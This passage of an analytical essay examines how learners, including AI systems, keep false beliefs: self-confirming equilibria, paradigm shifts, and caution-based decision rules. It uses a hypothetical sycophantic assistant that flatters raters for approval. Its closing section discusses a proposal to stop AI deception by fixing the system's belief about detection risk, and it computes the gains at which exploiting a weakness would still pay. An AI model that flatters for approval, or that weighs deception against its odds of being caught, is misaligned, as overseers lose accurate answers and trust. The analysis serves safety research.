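This audit measures approval, so it can only correct a belief about approval. If raters do prefer flattery, the audit will confirm that the system was right about them, and the developers will have to change what they reward. If people approve of answers because they can't see the mistakes, the audit needs cases with known answers. The bookkeeper thinks her assistant would point out nine mistakes in ten. She could put two deliberate mistakes into her accounts. If she is right about the assistant, there is only a 1 per cent chance that it will mention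 neither.

### Why people overlook their errors

People often have the evidence they need to correct a false belief but don't look at it. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) explain this by assuming that people attend only to information that is useful according to their own model of the world.

Their main example is a patient who takes medicine for colds. Suppose she is sure that only 30 per cent of her untreated colds clear up quickly, when in fact 60 per cent do and the medicine makes no difference. She is unsure how well the medicine works, so she keeps track of the colds she treats. She correctly learns that 60 per cent of these clear up quickly and concludes that the medicine has doubled her chances. She could discover her mistake by tracking her untreated colds too, but she thinks she already knows how often they clear up quickly.

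In this theory, a person gives up a model when an alternative makes what she has noticed overwhelmingly more probable. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that, whatever her model, she can ignore everything that would be useless if it were true and never notice an event she thought impossible. She may still learn by accident. If the patient had been unsure about her untreated colds, she would have kept track of them too and found her mistake. Similarly, in the base-rate experiment, people who didn't know the rates learned more from feedback than people who did.

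Large errors can last longer than small ones, since someone who is sure that a factor hardly matters has no reason to measure it. Overly broad categories also last longer than overly narrow ones. A bookkeeper who sorts her assistant's work into too many types will collect figures that show some types are alike, but if she treats all the work as one type, she has no reason to collect figures that would reveal different types.

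Delegation can make this worse. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out that someone who has other people or algorithms answer her questions may never discover that she is asking the wrong ones. For example, a manager might ask an assistant each month how many invoices went out late. She would get an accurate number, but because she no longer read the invoices herself, she might not notice that the late ones had all been waiting for her signature. An outsider may spot such a problem because he hasn't yet learned to ignore the same things.

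The theory deliberately assumes that people can see how every option would have turned out, so only inattention can keep them from correcting a false belief. If inattention is the real cause, a summary of existing data should help, as the running table did in the base-rate experiment.

### When a learner changes its model

A Bayesian never adopts a description that its model excludes, but people do sometimes change models. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a learner who uses one model while keeping a rival in mind. The learner compares how probable each model makes the data and switches when the ratio in the rival's favour passes a threshold. With a threshold of 20, the ratio of about 700 after the audit would make the sycophantic system switch.

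Without the audit, it might never switch models. While it always agrees, both its own model and the true one predict 60 per cent approval, so further data don't favour either. Ba proves that a wrong model can persist against every possible competing model, including the true one, under two conditions. Behaviour must be able to settle at a self-confirming equilibrium, and the learner must initially give enough probability to the beliefs that support that equilibrium.

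A learner will never switch away from a wrong model if it gives a prior probability of at least one divided by her threshold to a description that predicts current results perfectly. Suppose her threshold is 20 and the model gives that description a prior probability of 10 per cent. The model then makes the results at least a tenth as probable as the truth does, so the ratio of the two probabilities can't rise above 10, which is below her threshold. If the prior probability were only 2 per cent, the ratio could reach 50, and she might give up the model before settling into it.

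Lowering the threshold for switching models makes it easier for the learner to leave a wrong model, but it also makes it easier for a run of bad luck to drive her from a correct model to a wrong one, where she may then stay. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), adds that even the true model may not last if the learner considers an unlimited number of rival models, because some of them will happen to fit the noise.

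These results suggest which errors need outside help. Extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and learn nothing about it, while extremely optimistic ones trade and discover their mistake. Ba also finds that overconfidence, which reinforces itself as the consultant's did, lasts longer than underconfidence, and concludes that it needs more intervention.

### Judging a model by its results

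In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) ask what happens when a few members of a population start using a broader model than everyone else. They assume that models spread when the people who use them earn more.

A model that fits the data better doesn't always lead to better decisions. If the overconfident consultant had been certain of the true return, her results would always have fallen short of her forecasts, but she would have kept putting in the right amount of effort. Because she was willing to learn the return, her forecasts became accurate but her earnings fell, so her broader model would not spread.

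New models can also help indirectly. People who adopt one may take an action that others avoid, and the results may persuade the others to change even if the adopters earn no more than they do. However, Fudenberg and Lanzani show that a self-confirming equilibrium resists every such change of model, because the existing model already explains the current data. They also suggest that closed groups with similar preferences are more likely to keep their errors. If everyone in an office uses an assistant for the same few tasks, their combined experience may be no more informative than one person's.

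When people compete, a false belief can benefit the person who holds it. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* describes an "illusion of control", in which a player thinks that results depend only on her own actions. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production is free. If both understand this, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose the first firm ignores its rival, while the rival sees the first firm's output and maximizes its own profit by producing half of the difference between 12 and that output. The price then equals 6 minus half of the first firm's output. The first firm thinks this relationship comes only from its customers' demand, and it produces 6. The rival produces 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

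The mistake works like a commitment to produce a lot, and correcting it would lower the firm's profit by 2. But if two firms with this mistaken belief met and each produced 6, the price would fall to zero. The paper shows that the ranking of two models can reverse as one becomes more common, because people learn different things from different opponents. Profit is therefore an unreliable test of whether a belief is true.

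### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | What it can correct | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Beliefs that current behaviour never tests | Worse results if the untried option really is worse | The learner reads the new results through a wrong model |
| Raters not exposed to the system | Ratings that the system has already influenced | Finding such people and keeping them unexposed | They make the same mistake independently |
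| Discounting returned opinions | Evidence counted twice | Keeping track of where claims came from | It discards evidence that was partly new |
| More informative feedback | Beliefs about results that someone couldn't see | Collecting and reading it | People ignore or misinterpret it |
| A larger model class | A model that excludes the truth | More data | Untested beliefs stay untested |
| Decision rules that allow for misspecification | Losses from errors that nobody has identified | Missing some good opportunities | A wrong model that fits well raises no concern |
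| Beliefs restricted to high levels of risk | Recklessness | Missing safe opportunities | No evidence can correct unnecessary caution |

When the problem is a lack of evidence, exploration is often the remedy that sacrifices the least. The sycophantic system estimates that giving 20 honest answers would lose it four approvals, or 0.2 per answer, but it would actually gain four.

Using raters who have not been exposed to the system removes only the part of an error that the system introduced. In the experiment on judging faces, such raters would have avoided most of the bias, but not the part that the network had learned from people.

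To correct double counting, each party needs to give less weight to opinions the other may have learned from it. Reducing trust below the lock-in threshold still leaves both overconfident, so it is better for each to subtract its own contributions where it can.

If the model is wrong, statisticians usually enlarge it. Armstrong (2025) reviews methods for drawing valid conclusions from misspecified models and notes that many of them expand the model until one can defend it as correct. For the sycophantic system, this would mean estimating approval of agreement and approval of honesty separately. A more detailed model needs more data. If approval also varied across 30 topics, 20 honest answers on each would total 600. Enlarging only part of a model may also backfire, as it did for the consultant who could revise her view of the return but not of her ability.

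Research on changing an AI system's training in these ways is at an early stage. Horter and colleagues gave less weight to judgements that looked biased, and this helped a trained model, but only with biased judgements that the researchers had generated themselves.

### Giving people more to see

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich (Formenti, 2026), proves that more informative feedback can eliminate self-confirming outcomes but can't create new ones. Feedback counts as more informative than an alternative if, whatever a player does, she can infer from it everything about the other players' behaviour that she could infer from the alternative, and possibly more.

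A player's beliefs must agree with everything the player observes. Additional observations rule out some beliefs, and any behaviour that depended on those beliefs can no longer last.

The assistant could work through every hard task the bookkeeper keeps for herself and show her its answer after she finishes. Reading the answers would take her some time, but she would see how the assistant performs without relying on work she distrusts.

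The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular false belief will disappear. It compares steady states and doesn't describe how people reach them. It also requires beliefs to match the feedback exactly, so it doesn't cover a learner who settles on the least inaccurate belief that a wrong model allows. The flight instructor in Tversky and Kahneman's story saw every performance that followed her praise and criticism, but still misunderstood the effects of both.

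### Decision rules that allow for a wrong model

A learner may suspect that her model is wrong without knowing how. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, proposes a rule for this situation. The learner gives each action a cautious value:

value = minimum over p of [average payoff under p + KL(p, q) / λ]

Here q is her model's prediction for the action and p is any alternative to it. KL(p, q) is the divergence of q from p, calculated as if p were true. λ measures how worried she is that her model is wrong. When λ is close to zero, alternatives are penalized so heavily that she effectively trusts q. When λ is large, she gives more weight to alternatives in which the action turns out badly. If she is unsure which version of her model is best, she averages the values across versions, weighting each by how likely she thinks that version is to be the best.

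The new idea is to make λ depend on her experience, so that it is higher when her models have explained past results badly. In the version of the sycophancy example where users approve of only 20 per cent of agreeing answers and 40 per cent of honest ones, the system keeps switching between the two, expecting an average score of 0.5 and getting 0.35. Suppose it could also decline to take a side, which always scores 0.45. An ordinary maximiser would never decline, because it would keep expecting 0.5 from the other options even though they average less.

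Under Lanzani's rule, the poor forecasts raise λ. At λ = 1, the cautious value of agreeing or being honest is −ln[(1 + e⁻¹)/2] = 0.38, so the system declines to take a side. It makes this switch once λ exceeds about 0.4. Its forecasts then come true, λ falls, and the system may go back to its old behaviour. Lanzani shows that such cycles can continue indefinitely and uses them to explain swings between cautious and aggressive monetary policy.

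A learner who judges her model's performance too forgivingly ends up at an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium, while one who is too demanding ends up preparing for the worst case. Lanzani proves that a learner who uses a statistician's likelihood-ratio test avoids both problems. In the long run, she earns at least what she could have guaranteed herself, even if her model is wrong, and has no regrets if it is right.

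Some indirect evidence suggests that people behave like this. Lanzani cites research by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky in which about 40 per cent of people held beliefs that fit a simplified, linear version of the tax schedule, but fewer acted on them. One would expect this from people who don't fully trust their simplification.

The rule can't detect an error that causes no bad forecasts, so it would miss the error of the system that always agrees and correctly expects 60 per cent approval. Lanzani finds that even a learner whose model contains the truth ends up at a self-confirming equilibrium, where beliefs about untried actions may be false.

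Caution can protect such beliefs. Formenti shows that, if players can observe their payoffs and consider only alternatives that fit their feedback, greater aversion to uncertainty can add self-confirming outcomes but can't remove any. An untried option looks worse to a more cautious player, while the familiar one keeps its known value. The bookkeeper values keeping a task at 0.5, so she would never delegate if she thought the assistant's success rate might be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 and judged it by the worst case.

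Without those assumptions, caution can also undermine a good outcome. In one of Formenti's examples, a player chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if her partner cooperates and 0 otherwise. Her partner always cooperates, and her feedback shows this. If she is moderately cautious, she values the option at 0.75 and takes it, but if she is more cautious, she can value it below 0.5 and turn down a payoff of 1.

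### Restricting an AI system to pessimistic beliefs

Xu and colleagues propose limiting which beliefs an AI system can hold, an approach they call subjective model engineering. They apply it mainly to preventing deception. If the system can only believe that the risk of getting caught is high, deceiving people will never look worthwhile to it, whatever the evidence.

The required level of risk depends on the payoffs. In Xu and colleagues' security game, reporting a weakness earned 10 points and exploiting it gained or lost 100, so the threshold was (100 − 10)/(100 + 100), or 45 per cent. They prove that the system will always be honest in the long run if every level of risk it can believe in is above that threshold.

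They suggest three ways of building in such a limit. Developers could add a separate module for assessing risk, whose estimates can't fall below a set minimum. They could train the system on more examples of failure and caution. Or they could disable the circuits that represent a low risk of detection, if they could find them.

A fixed minimum would protect only against exploits with gains up to a certain size. If exploiting the weakness earned 1,000 points, it would be worthwhile at any risk below (1,000 − 10)/(1,000 + 100), or 90 per cent. A system that always put the risk at 50 per cent or more would turn down the original exploit but might take this one. The developers would need to know the largest possible gain in advance.

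The restriction also makes the system needlessly cautious, as Xu and colleagues' analysis of low-risk cases shows. This does no harm when the risk is deception, since we don't want a system that exploits weaknesses whenever it is unlikely to get caught, but other risks are worth taking. Suppose an assistant can correct an account, which is worth 10 if the correction is right and −10 if it is wrong, or leave the account alone for 0. If its model rules out any chance of error below 55 per cent, it will never correct anything. If its true chance of error is 5 per cent, it forgoes an average of 9 per account. Like the investors who stay out of the market, it would produce no evidence against its pessimism. Forcing it to try some corrections wouldn't help, because its model excludes the true chance of error.

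The proposal therefore makes most sense for actions that a system should avoid regardless of the actual risk. In Xu and colleagues' model, removing those actions from the system's options would work equally well and wouldn't require a false belief about risk. This doesn't settle whether developers could reliably do either in a large network.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea only by describing the risk in a system prompt. They didn't train a model to hold such beliefs, so the experiment can't show whether the restriction would last or whether it would spread to harmless risks. Side effects are a concern because even the short instruction to put accuracy first made all eight current models tested with it fail more often when validation was appropriate.
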